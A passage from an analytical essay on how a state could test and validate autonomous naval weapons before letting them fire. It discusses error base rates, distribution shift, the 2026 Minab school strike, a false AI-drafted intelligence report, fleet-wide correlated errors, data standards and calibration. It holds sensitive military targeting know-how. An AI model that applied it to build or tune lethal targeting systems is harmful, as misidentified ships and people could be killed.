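The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. State A's fleet would face a worse ratio than the Patriot did, because in peacetime thousands of ships may pass for every attacker, and there may be no attackers at all. If its testers measured only the share of ships that the vehicles classified correctly, they could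 miss this problem.

### A confident model and a new sensor

Trained models can also fail when the view changes. A 2021 report by the news site Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It performed well on its first data, in which one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The developers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

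The change of sensor and angle was a distribution shift that took the program outside its operating envelope. Testing on data from the second sensor exposed the problem before anyone relied on the program in combat. A test that reused images from the original sensor, or that only compared the model's outputs with each other, would have missed it.

Overconfidence makes such a failure more dangerous because it makes the firing threshold ineffective. Suppose State A sets the threshold at 0.9 because it regards a needless sinking as nine times as bad as a missed attack, but only a quarter of the ships scoring 0.9 are really attacking. If a missed attack counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 from firing and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 from holding fire. The vehicles would still fire, because the score meets the threshold, even though firing has 27 times the expected harm of holding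 fire.

This trial shows how the failure happens, but its results cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a system built today. The program was experimental, Simpson gave only round figures, and AI models have improved greatly since 2021.

### Target recognition in weather, camouflage and combat

Few more recent figures are public. The best known concern the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the data-analysis company Palantir built for the US military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The data are at least two years old and do not separate missed targets from harmless objects that Maven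 labelled as targets. This distinction matters because only the second kind of error leads directly to a wrongful attack.

Livingstone also interviewed Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the war against Russia. Matviyuk said automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged, but works well in large offensives against targets in the open. This is one manufacturer's rough estimate, and it concerns missed targets, but it shows that accuracy depends on what the enemy does. A test result may therefore no longer hold once the enemy changes its habits.

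Every Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone spoke to has a human operator make the final decision to strike. These are companies, not governments, and there may be only a few of them, but they have more combat experience with this technology than almost anyone. Their caution is some evidence of what a reasonable user would do.

AI planning tools have shown similar trouble with weather. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software drafted attack plans for officers to consider. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that it made subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the conditions. In TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who described the results says a plan might, for example, assign an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. The general expected later versions to account for such details but said that people would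 have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. It takes an expert to catch one wrong component in a plausible plan, and an officer in a hurry may approve the plan without noticing the error.

This evidence puts State A on notice that recognition may get much worse in bad weather, from a new angle or when the appearance is unfamiliar. Because it doesn't give an error rate for State A's own vehicles, State A would have to measure the decline under its own conditions before relying on the fleet.

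### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), a US military investigation preliminarily found that American forces had carried out the attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its full review.

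The best-supported cause is outdated data. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the review. American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images indicate that a wall separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

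AI's role is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials thought some personnel relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old information.

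Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users relied on it for a check that it did not make. That would be human deference without a software fault. Nobody in these reports claims that a model misclassified a current picture of the school as a barracks.

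Human approval did not prevent the Minab school strike. CNN (via KEYT) reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and CNN's sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency". Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, but his is an outsider's opinion (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

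Several ordinary precautions could have caught the error. Analysts could have compared old satellite images with new ones, or the military could have barred approval of any target whose record was older than a set limit. The military could also have kept enough staff to check targets. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to confirm them.

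After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If the company could add these checks within months, they were probably feasible before the war. The checks will create a new risk if staff defer to them and treat the absence of a flag as proof that the record is sound.

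A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. Although the mission was applying the wartime duty to verify targets, and the United States intended to attack Iran, the case is still relevant to State A. A fully autonomous weapon using the same outdated record would have struck without even an approval step at which someone could have heeded the warnings.

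### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another error from the same war came closer to starting a new conflict. In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), it described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026) traces the report to an analyst at a special operations command who had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

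The report identified the ship correctly but was wrong about what the ship was doing. The error is therefore the nearest recent parallel to State A's misreading of State B's warships, although the chatbot only produced text and people did everything else. If American forces had boarded the ship and its crew or the Chinese navy had resisted, the United States could have ended up fighting China, which was not in the war. Having a second analyst read the original manifest before the report went out would have been a simple precaution.

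### One error across a whole fleet

Human crews tend to make different mistakes even when they have the same training, but copies of the same model produce the same output whenever they receive the same input, so they make the same mistakes. According to the Hungarian site Corvinak, manufacturers mass-produce weapon systems with virtually identical hardware and software, so a state should assess the combined risk of all the copies in use rather than the risk of each one alone.

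Suppose that 20 patrols each meet a ship of a type that is new to the region. If human crews run the patrols, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly firing, the average is one wrongful attack, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. If identical vehicles run the patrols, and there is a 5% chance that their shared model misreads this type of ship, the average is still one wrongful attack, but the actual number will be either 0 or 20. Real vehicles' errors would probably be only partly correlated, because distance, noise and angle change what each sensor picks up.

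The difference matters a great deal to whether a war begins. State B might accept that one sinking was an accident. But if its ships came under fire in 20 places on the same day, it would have strong reason to think that State A had planned the attack, and it might respond before anyone could explain.

Shared software also makes it less useful for State A to require two vehicles to agree before either fires. If each vehicle mistakes one harmless ship in 100 for a target and the errors are independent, both will make the mistake on only one ship in 10,000. But if both run the same model on similar sonar data, they may make nearly all the same mistakes, and the second vehicle would add almost no protection. A different kind of sensor, or software that another team built from other data, would provide a better check.

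One advantage of identical software is that a single correction can repair every vehicle. To benefit, State A has to be able to suspend the whole fleet after the first unexplained launch, which is harder when vehicles spend long periods underwater and out of contact. It could also deploy a few vehicles before the rest. But a first year without incident would be weak evidence that the fleet was safe, because the vehicles might not yet have encountered a ship that triggers the shared fault.

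## When is the training data good enough?

Deeks thinks a reasonable state would train its system on enough high-quality data. How much is enough depends on what the system has to do and where. A thousand sonar recordings might be plenty for telling a submarine from a whale in one bay, but useless for telling a frigate from a ferry in a crowded strait. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that a self-driving car trained on data from London will perform better in London. A state therefore has to judge its data against a stated task and a stated range of operating conditions.

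*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the data a system collects after deployment must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its makers used to develop and test it. All of these requirements are difficult to meet in conflict.

A raw count also misleads because many examples nearly repeat one another. Suppose State A films 200 ships and keeps 1,000 frames of each, which gives it 200,000 images. If the model's results on frames of the same ship have a correlation of 0.9, then for estimating an average error rate those images are worth only about

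200,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9) ≈ 222

independent ones, which is hardly more than the number of ships.

### Six properties that a tester can check

Coverage means that the data include the conditions inside the operating envelope. Blanchard and Bruun warn of datasets that treat one region's features as universal, such as those that use Western church architecture to represent all protected buildings. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy aviator quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, blames brittle performance on data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Driverless-car companies can collect more data, but a military may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little else. Even extensive experience in one place does not remove the problem. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026)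 notes that most self-driving development and deployment has taken place in San Francisco, where missed detections are still one of the four general types of crash.

Rare cases need separate attention because ordinary collection seldom captures them. If 5,000 ships pass each year, and one passage in 10,000 involves a warship with a steering failure, State A will record one such case every two years on average and will have to stage others. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes the same shortage on land. Soldiers do not surrender often, so datasets often contain too few examples of surrender. Experts at a SIPRI workshop considered a hypothetical weapon that holds fire when it detects raised arms, and several objected that people in some cultures surrender with other gestures.

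Accurate labels matter for testing as well as for training. If analysts mislabel 1% of the test images, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, so the test cannot confirm that a system errs only once in 10,000 cases. Having two analysts label each image independently catches slips but not mistakes that come from shared assumptions. Taking the label from a source other than the image, such as port records, is safer.

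Training data are current if they still describe present conditions. SIPRI uses "data drift" for distribution shift that builds up as a conflict changes conditions on the ground. For instance, the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. The Minab strike, which relied on an outdated record, shows the risk of not setting an expiry date for data.

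Known origin means a record of who collected each item, with which sensor, and what anyone did to it afterwards. Without this record, a state cannot judge the coverage of its data or notice tampering. The record can be hard to get because many military systems build on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by private companies, and those companies may treat their data as a trade secret. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system whose training data they could not inspect, but it is unclear how many governments would insist on this. A buyer can check where a recording came from without understanding the model's inner workings. Some technical experts think that nobody can audit a machine learning system adequately, which may be true of those inner workings.

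International work on training data for military AI is fairly recent. UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series Benchmark II* (2026) lists data practices among six priority themes for military AI that came out of a March 2024 meeting in Bellagio, Italy. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina looks for lessons in civilian data governance and examines the implications of data with both civilian and military uses.

Developers can easily fail to keep training data separate from test data. If State A's developers shuffle their 200,000 frames and set aside a random tenth, nearly every ship in the test will also be in the training data. The model can then pass by memorizing those ships. The developers should divide the data by ship and by voyage. Someone else should hold the test data, because developers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its score on the same test will gradually fit it to that test.

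State A's navy could write these properties into a contract as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real programme would have to derive them from the reliability it needs to prove.

| Property | Example of a requirement | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 30 separate encounters for every permitted combination of ship type, weather, angle and sensor | Count encounters, not images, in each combination |
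| Rare cases | At least 20 encounters of each kind on an agreed list, such as a warship under tow | Compare the data with the list, which naval officers write without the developer |
| Accurate labels | Fewer than 1 label in 1,000 wrong | Check a random sample against port records |
| Currency | No recording older than three years, and every ship class now using the strait included | Compare recording dates and ship classes with current traffic records |
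| Known origin | Collector, sensor, place, date and later edits recorded for every item | Trace a random sample back to the original recordings |
| Separation | No ship or voyage in both the training data and the test data | Search both sets for matching ships and near-identical images |

### A ship classifier trained on one sea

Suppose State A equips its vehicles with a daylight camera and an infrared camera, and trains a model to sort ships into five types. The state collected almost all of its training images in clear weather in one sea. Its testers divide the problem into 120 cells, one for each combination of five ship types, three kinds of weather, four viewing angles and two cameras.

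The table groups the cells by weather and camera. Its last column gives the share of images that the vehicles will take in each condition when they patrol the strait.

| Conditions | Test images | Correct | Share on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daylight camera | 45,000 | 98% | 50% |
| Clear, infrared camera | 4,000 | 94% | 10% |
| Rain, daylight camera | 900 | 70% | 15% |
| Rain, infrared camera | 100 | 60% | 5% |
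| Fog, either camera | 0 | Unknown | 20% |

The model classifies 97.1% of the test images correctly, but that average leaves out fog because the 40 fog cells are empty. If State A weights the results by the conditions on patrol instead, the accuracy is somewhere between 72% and 92%, depending on how well the model does in fog. Narrowing that range requires images taken in fog.

Rows that look well covered may also have gaps. All 900 daylight-camera images taken in rain might show cargo ships from the side, in which case the 70% doesn't measure how well the model performs on warships in rain. Or perhaps only 30 of the 45,000 clear daylight images show a warship head-on, and the model gets 12 of them wrong. That 40% error rate, in what may be the most dangerous cell, would lower the overall score by only 0.024 percentage points.

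Filling every cell soon becomes impractical. If the testers add distance, sea state and time of day, with three values each, the 120 cells become 3,240. Software testers often make sure instead that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. For the original 120 cells, 20 well-chosen combinations are enough. This method can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a warship seen head-on in fog, so State A would still have to choose the most dangerous combinations and fill those cells.

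When a cell remains empty, State A can collect more data, create artificial data, or bar the vehicles from firing in those conditions. State A would struggle to defend deploying the vehicles based on the 97.1%, because breaking that figure down by condition requires only the test results and a record of the conditions in each image.

### Recognising a ship and predicting an attack

Even if every cell were full, the data would only help the vehicles recognise what kind of ship is in front of them. To avoid sinking State B's warships, the vehicles would also have to judge whether the ships were about to attack, and State A would have hardly any examples of that.

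Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, doubts that there are enough relevant, complete and accurate data on self-defence between states. Tools that predict crime within a country can learn from many cases, but there have been relatively few armed attacks between states since 1945. Roscini also quotes Deeks and colleagues, who observe that the circumstances are "so vastly diverse that comparisons across examples may be irrelevant". A useful forecast might have to account for troop movements, politics within and between states, economic interests and human psychology. Many older records are also hard to find or exist only on paper.

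Some evidence on the other side comes from attempts to forecast conflict. Deeks and colleagues cite a report in which the US Defense Science Board thought early-warning systems might soon be achievable, because very large datasets could contain predictive clues. They also mention political scientists who used machine learning to identify changes in authoritarian regimes' news coverage before armed conflicts. Success at forecasting tension between two countries would give State A only a little reason to trust its vehicles to decide, within seconds, that a particular frigate is about to fire, because the forecast and the decision serve different purposes.

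State A could easily collect examples of ships that do not attack, but having far more of these than examples of attacks creates another problem. If the data contained a million harmless passages and three attacks, a model that always answered "not attacking" would be right 99.9997% of the time. Developers can give the three attacks extra weight in training, but the model may then learn to rely on incidental details of those attacks, such as the weather on those three days.

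Some of the most relevant cases can never have a reliable label. If a state fires first at a ship it believes is about to attack, nobody finds out whether the ship would have attacked. A developer who labels the case "attacking" is trusting the judgment that the model is supposed to improve on.

State A could give its vehicles the easier task of detecting that a ship has already launched a missile or torpedo. Test ranges and naval exercises can produce many recordings of launches, and the label depends on a physical event instead of a captain's intentions. State A would give up the chance to fire first, which could be dangerous if its enemies' weapons take only seconds to arrive. But it could at least show that it had relevant data, which on present evidence a state could hardly do if it let a system fire on a prediction alone.

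### Simulated and synthetic data

Synthetic data are data that a simulation or algorithm generates to reproduce some properties of real data. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) covers rules-based methods, agent-based methods and deep learning. State A could use a rules-based method to draw a known frigate in fog by applying the physics of light. In an agent-based simulation, it could give virtual captains instructions and record what their ships do. It could also train a deep learning generator on real images to produce new ones that resemble them.

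Synthetic data are most promising for showing how objects look in situations the training data don't cover. *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (Mantellassi, 2024) reports that armed forces can create images of objects from new angles and in new conditions, and reduce the cost of collecting and labelling data. In the fog example, the label is exact because the software records which ship it drew.

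Mantellassi also warns that synthetic data can repeat the biases of the data they come from, or even reinterpret them. Repeatedly training a model on the output of its own earlier versions can cause "model collapse", in which the model no longer reflects the original data and its accuracy drops sharply. This is less of a concern for a physics simulation, or for a single round of generation from real images, because neither involves repeated training on a model's own output. A more common danger for State A is that its model learns some feature of the drawn fog that real fog lacks.

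Mantellassi's report summarises an expert seminar and does not measure how well any particular targeting model performs. State A would have to measure that itself by training one version of its classifier with the drawn images and one without, then comparing both on real images taken in fog. It therefore needs some real examples from the cells it is trying to fill, because testing only on drawn fog would show only that the model can handle images from the state's own simulator.

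Simulating an *attack* is much harder. Deeks and colleagues note that software became stronger than any human at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. They suggest that a self-defence system could similarly run through millions of possible attacks and responses and estimate the probability of each outcome. Roscini objects that a game has a limited number of players and restricted moves, whereas a real crisis has an unlimited number of variables.

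Roscini's objection seems right for another reason. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the software gets a correct answer at the end of every game. A naval simulation has no such rule for when a captain will open fire. An analyst has to write one, and the model then learns the analyst's theory. A million simulated attacks based on one theory provide little more evidence of how real captains behave than a single example would. They can still reveal faults, such as the vehicles sinking a fishing boat for no good reason, but they can't establish that the vehicles would infer State B's intentions correctly.

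### Bias and the difference between civilians and fighters

If State A used a similar system on land, the system would also have to tell civilians from fighters. SIPRI defines bias in military AI as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people or groups that is systemic and unfair. The risk of bias is greatest where fighters wear no uniforms and developers have to use proxies, which are indirect signs such as how people move or communicate.

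A system that relies on proxies to identify threats can flag civilians. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers may also use them widely. Similarly, a system may flag a group of men with rifles who are hunting or celebrating. Bias can also make a system miss civilians. A tool trained on few images of people in wheelchairs may not detect them near a target, so the attackers underestimate the harm the attack will cause. Removing sensitive details such as ethnicity from the data does not reliably prevent bias, because a model can learn other patterns that correlate with those details.

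Training data can be misleading even when every label is correct. Suppose that 1% of the people in each of two districts are fighters, but the army watches one district five times as closely and finds five times as many fighters there. A model trained on these records would rate people in the closely watched district as five times as likely to be fighters. If the army then watches that district even more closely, the next dataset will be more skewed.

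An average can hide this kind of error, as it hid the fog cells. If a system wrongly marks 2% of civilians in a majority group and 20% in a minority that makes up 5% of the population, its overall error rate is only 2.9%. Roscini writes that Israel's Lavender system, which rates how likely Palestinian men are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, seems to have produced false positives in 10% of cases during testing. That single figure does not show whether errors were more common for some groups of civilians than for others.

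The legal consequences depend partly on what the state could have foreseen. SIPRI argues that negligent data selection, such as relying only on material from Western media, could breach the duty to take precautions in attack even if nobody intended harm. It is unsettled whether humanitarian law's ban on discriminatory treatment also applies to choosing targets. SIPRI based its 2025 report on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The report explains convincingly how bias could cause harm, but does not measure how often it does.

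The experts SIPRI consulted warned that collecting better data on local people could mean more surveillance. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that autonomous weapons risk making mass surveillance normal in peacetime as well as in war. Most of the SIPRI experts would avoid much of the problem by keeping these weapons out of populated areas and allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature.

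State A's fleet already meets most of that description, but a similar bias could affect it. If the training examples of attacks come mainly from exercises in which State A's crews imitate one rival navy, the model may learn to rate ships shaped like the rival's as dangerous whatever they do. Testers could check for this by simulating the same harmless manoeuvre with ships of different navies and comparing the scores.

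### Holding fire when an input is unfamiliar

Critics of autonomous weapons can object that no dataset will ever cover war. *Known Unknowns* supports them, arguing that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample a system's makers use to build and verify it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example from a video of a 2020 demonstration. A company executive praised an algorithm for distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but in the same video the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

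Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "inevitable and unforeseeable" in a UNIDIR press release (2021). Their inevitability would undermine a state's defence that they were unforeseeable, and a tribunal could reasonably ask what the state did to limit the damage.

One option is for State A to use the vehicles only in conditions that its data cover, so that the data need not cover all naval warfare. It can confine the vehicles to one strait, forbid them to fire in fog, and bring them home when the data expire. Instruments can measure position, date and visibility, and ordinary software can block a launch when any of them is outside the limits. But no simple instrument can detect that a ship has an unusual hull or is behaving in a way that is absent from the training data.

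Engineers have several methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The simplest is to treat a low confidence score as a sign of unfamiliarity and let the system act only when the score is high. This often fails because a model can give a very high score to an input quite unlike its training data, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program did.

A second method measures distance. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its features, so similar images end up close together. Let *z*(*x*) be the list for a new image *x*, and let *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on be the lists for the training images. The system computes

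*d*(*x*) = the smallest distance between *z*(*x*) and any *z*ᵢ

and holds fire if *d*(*x*) exceeds a limit. Developers can set the limit using familiar images that they kept out of training, for example so that 99% of those images pass. If 5,000 familiar ships sail past each year and the vehicles assess each one once, about 50 will then trigger a false warning, which a human team could probably review. A stricter limit catches more unfamiliar ships but produces more false warnings.

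A third method is to train several models separately and have the system hold fire when they disagree. This works less well if they all learned from the same data.

A detector is hard to test because its developers need examples of things they have not thought of. They can partly test it by leaving one ship type, or all the images from one sea, out of the training data and then checking whether the detector flags them as unfamiliar. State A has good reason not to rely on a detector that misses many of them. Catching nearly all of them is encouraging, but the detector may still miss unfamiliar things of a different kind.

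Holding fire is also risky, because the attack may be real, and an enemy that knows about the detector could disguise its ships to look unfamiliar. If State A regards a needless sinking as nine times as bad as a missed attack, it should usually accept this risk, especially if the vehicles can alert a person in time.

The most serious weakness of distance-based detection is that it compares only the features the model learned to use. Popular Science describes an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. A detector might miss that error because the model's features for the radiators would be similar to those for people in its training data. State A's vehicles could make the same kind of mistake with State B's warships. If the ships belonged to a common class and crossed the strait in clear weather, their images would be close to many in the training data. The detector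 would report nothing unusual, although the vehicles had no sound basis for judging what the ships would do next.

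## What should developmental and operational testing each establish?

Testers have to put the system through encounters and record what it does, because even excellent data cannot show that State A's vehicles would hold fire as State B's warships pass. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, the system's real users operate the complete system under realistic conditions before the state fields it.

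Developmental testers can run millions of simulated encounters and inspect the software to find out why a score was too high, but they mostly check the system against written requirements. Operational testers see far fewer encounters and may never learn why an error happened, but they can discover problems that nobody thought to include in the requirements. For instance, no test of the Patriot's software alone would have revealed that the battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked identification codes.

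### From a legal rule to a testable requirement

The rule "do not fire on a vessel in innocent passage" is hard to test as it stands, because innocence is a legal judgment. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lists activities that make passage non-innocent, including weapons practice, launching aircraft and gathering intelligence.

The rule is also too narrow, because a fleet could pass every test about innocent passage and still unlawfully sink a spy ship. A warship that spies on the coast is not in innocent passage, but it is not attacking anyone. If it ignores State A's laws and a request to comply, Article 30 allows State A to order it out of the territorial sea, but not to sink it.

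The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives an example of how engineers can go wrong at this stage. A team wants a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If the team writes detailed rules, the rules may conflict (touch nothing, but grasp the tool) or leave gaps, since no list can name every object that might enter the workspace. If the team deletes the behaviour as untestable, the designers do not know what to build.

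State A could avoid both mistakes by tying the requirement to events that instruments can record. If it chooses the cautious design, in which the vehicles respond only after a ship has launched a weapon, the requirement could read: "Inside the operating envelope, the system shall not command a launch against a vessel that has not launched a weapon." This covers the spy ship as well as the innocent one.

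A fleet that never fired would meet this requirement, so State A needs a second one, such as detecting at least 95% of weapon launches within ten seconds. Testers have to measure both on the same version of the software, because developers can easily improve one by making the other worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a contractor is rewarded for detecting chemical attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may give too many false alarms to be usable. A false alarm could cause State A's fleet to sink a ship, so the testers should find out which errors the developers' training and contract penalised.

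Lawyers and naval officers should help write the scenarios, because an engineer might not think to include a warship that stops in the strait with engine trouble, which the Convention allows for a ship in distress. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for test scenarios that include the factors relevant to humanitarian law, and the same reasoning applies to the law on the resort to force. Conroy also thinks autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, which favours a requirement based on a physical launch over one based on a captain's intentions.

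### Average performance and worst cases

The first developmental test uses held-out data. According to the Department of Defense, developers typically set aside 10% to 30% of their data and may divide it into one set for themselves and others for outside testers. If the test data closely resemble the training data, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. If they are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning much. Researchers are still working on ways to measure this similarity, so testers have to rely partly on expert judgment.

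An average score on held-out data can hide rare but severe errors. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, so testers can try selected combinations and estimate what happens in between. With a trained model, a tiny change in input can change the output sharply, and failures may be scattered throughout the operating envelope. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods.

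One way to look for the worst cases is an automated search:

1. The testers start with a simulated harmless passage that gets a low score.
2. A program makes many small changes to it, such as turning the ship slightly, roughening the sea or moving a ferry closer.
3. The program keeps the change that raises the score most and repeats the process from there.

After a few hundred rounds, it might find that a frigate turning towards a vehicle in light rain scores above the firing threshold. Random testing could easily miss this. If dangerous combinations make up one in 10,000 possible scenarios, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

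The failure rate in such a search does not estimate how often the vehicles would fail at sea, because the program is designed to find failures. To estimate that, State A also needs a representative sample of ordinary passages. An expert has to check that the scenarios the program finds could really happen.

Testers can also use metamorphic testing when nobody knows the correct score. They change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if they move an encounter a mile along a uniform stretch of coast, the score should stay almost the same. A large change reveals a fault, even if experts disagree about what the score should be.

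State A should also test just inside and just outside every limit of the operating envelope. If the vehicles may fire only when visibility is at least two kilometres, tests at 2.1 kilometres measure how well the model performs near the limit, and tests at 1.9 kilometres check whether the ordinary software blocks a launch as it should.

That blocking software can be short and simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it never permits a launch when its visibility reading is too low, although the proof does not help if the visibility sensor is wrong. Such proofs are harder for trained models. The Department of Defense mentions a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. More fundamentally, engineers would have to define a harmless ship in terms of sonar readings or pixels before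 they could prove that the model never fires on one.

### Does 90% confidence mean right nine times in ten?

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, a ship launches a weapon in nine out of ten of the encounters that a calibrated model scores at 0.9. The Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program was badly calibrated.

To check calibration, testers group encounters with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of real launches. Here is an invented result for 1,000 test encounters:

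| Average score | Encounters | Real launches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 0 points |
| 0.50 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 20 points |

A common summary weights each gap by the number of encounters in the group. Here that gives

0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 percentage points.

The gap is 20 points among the high scores that could cause a launch, even though the average gap of five points may look acceptable. State A should therefore set a separate pass mark for scores near the firing threshold.

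Developers can often correct the scores by fitting a curve to results like these, so that a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.7. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but it does not make the model better at telling a launch from a distress flare. For example, if launches occur in 26% of encounters, a model that gives every encounter a score of 0.26 is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying launches.

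Calibration can also disappear when the fleet leaves the test range, because real launches are much rarer at sea. If only the proportion of launches changes, then

odds at sea = odds in the test × (launches per harmless passage at sea ÷ launches per harmless passage in the test).

Suppose half the test encounters included a launch, and a launch occurred in nine out of ten encounters scored 0.9, giving odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 1,000 encounters at sea includes a launch, the odds for the same score fall to 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of less than 1%. The vehicles would need a test score of about 0.9999 for the probability of a launch at sea to be 90%.

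In peacetime, even one launch in 1,000 encounters is far too high an estimate, and nobody knows the true rate. State A still has to choose a figure, because using the raw test scores amounts to assuming that launches are as common at sea as in the test. It could reasonably choose a low figure, record its reasons and check how much the results depend on that choice.

The Department of Defense uses "calibrated" differently, to describe operators whose trust in a system matches what it can do. Operators can be calibrated in this sense even when the model is not, because experienced operators may know that the model's confidence is too high and allow for it. When State A's vehicles fire by themselves, no operator makes that allowance.

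### Simulated seas and real hardware

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. State A can stage only a tiny fraction of these with real ships, so it needs simulation. A simulator can run faster than real time and include encounters that would be too dangerous to stage.

The results depend on how closely the simulator resembles the sea. Trained models can respond to artificial details, as with the drawn fog, so the Department of Defense expects simulators validated for conventional weapons to need validating again for systems that use AI.

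State A could validate its simulator by recording real passages, rebuilding each one in the simulator and running the vehicles' software on both versions. It should use passages that the simulator's builders did not see, since they may have adjusted the simulator to match the ones they knew. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the variability of the results as well as their averages.

Suppose State A does this with 40 passages. The average scores are similar, at 0.12 for the real recordings and 0.11 in the simulator, but the highest score is 0.78 for the real recordings and only 0.25 in the simulator. Launches result from the highest scores, so the simulator has failed to reproduce the encounters that matter most.

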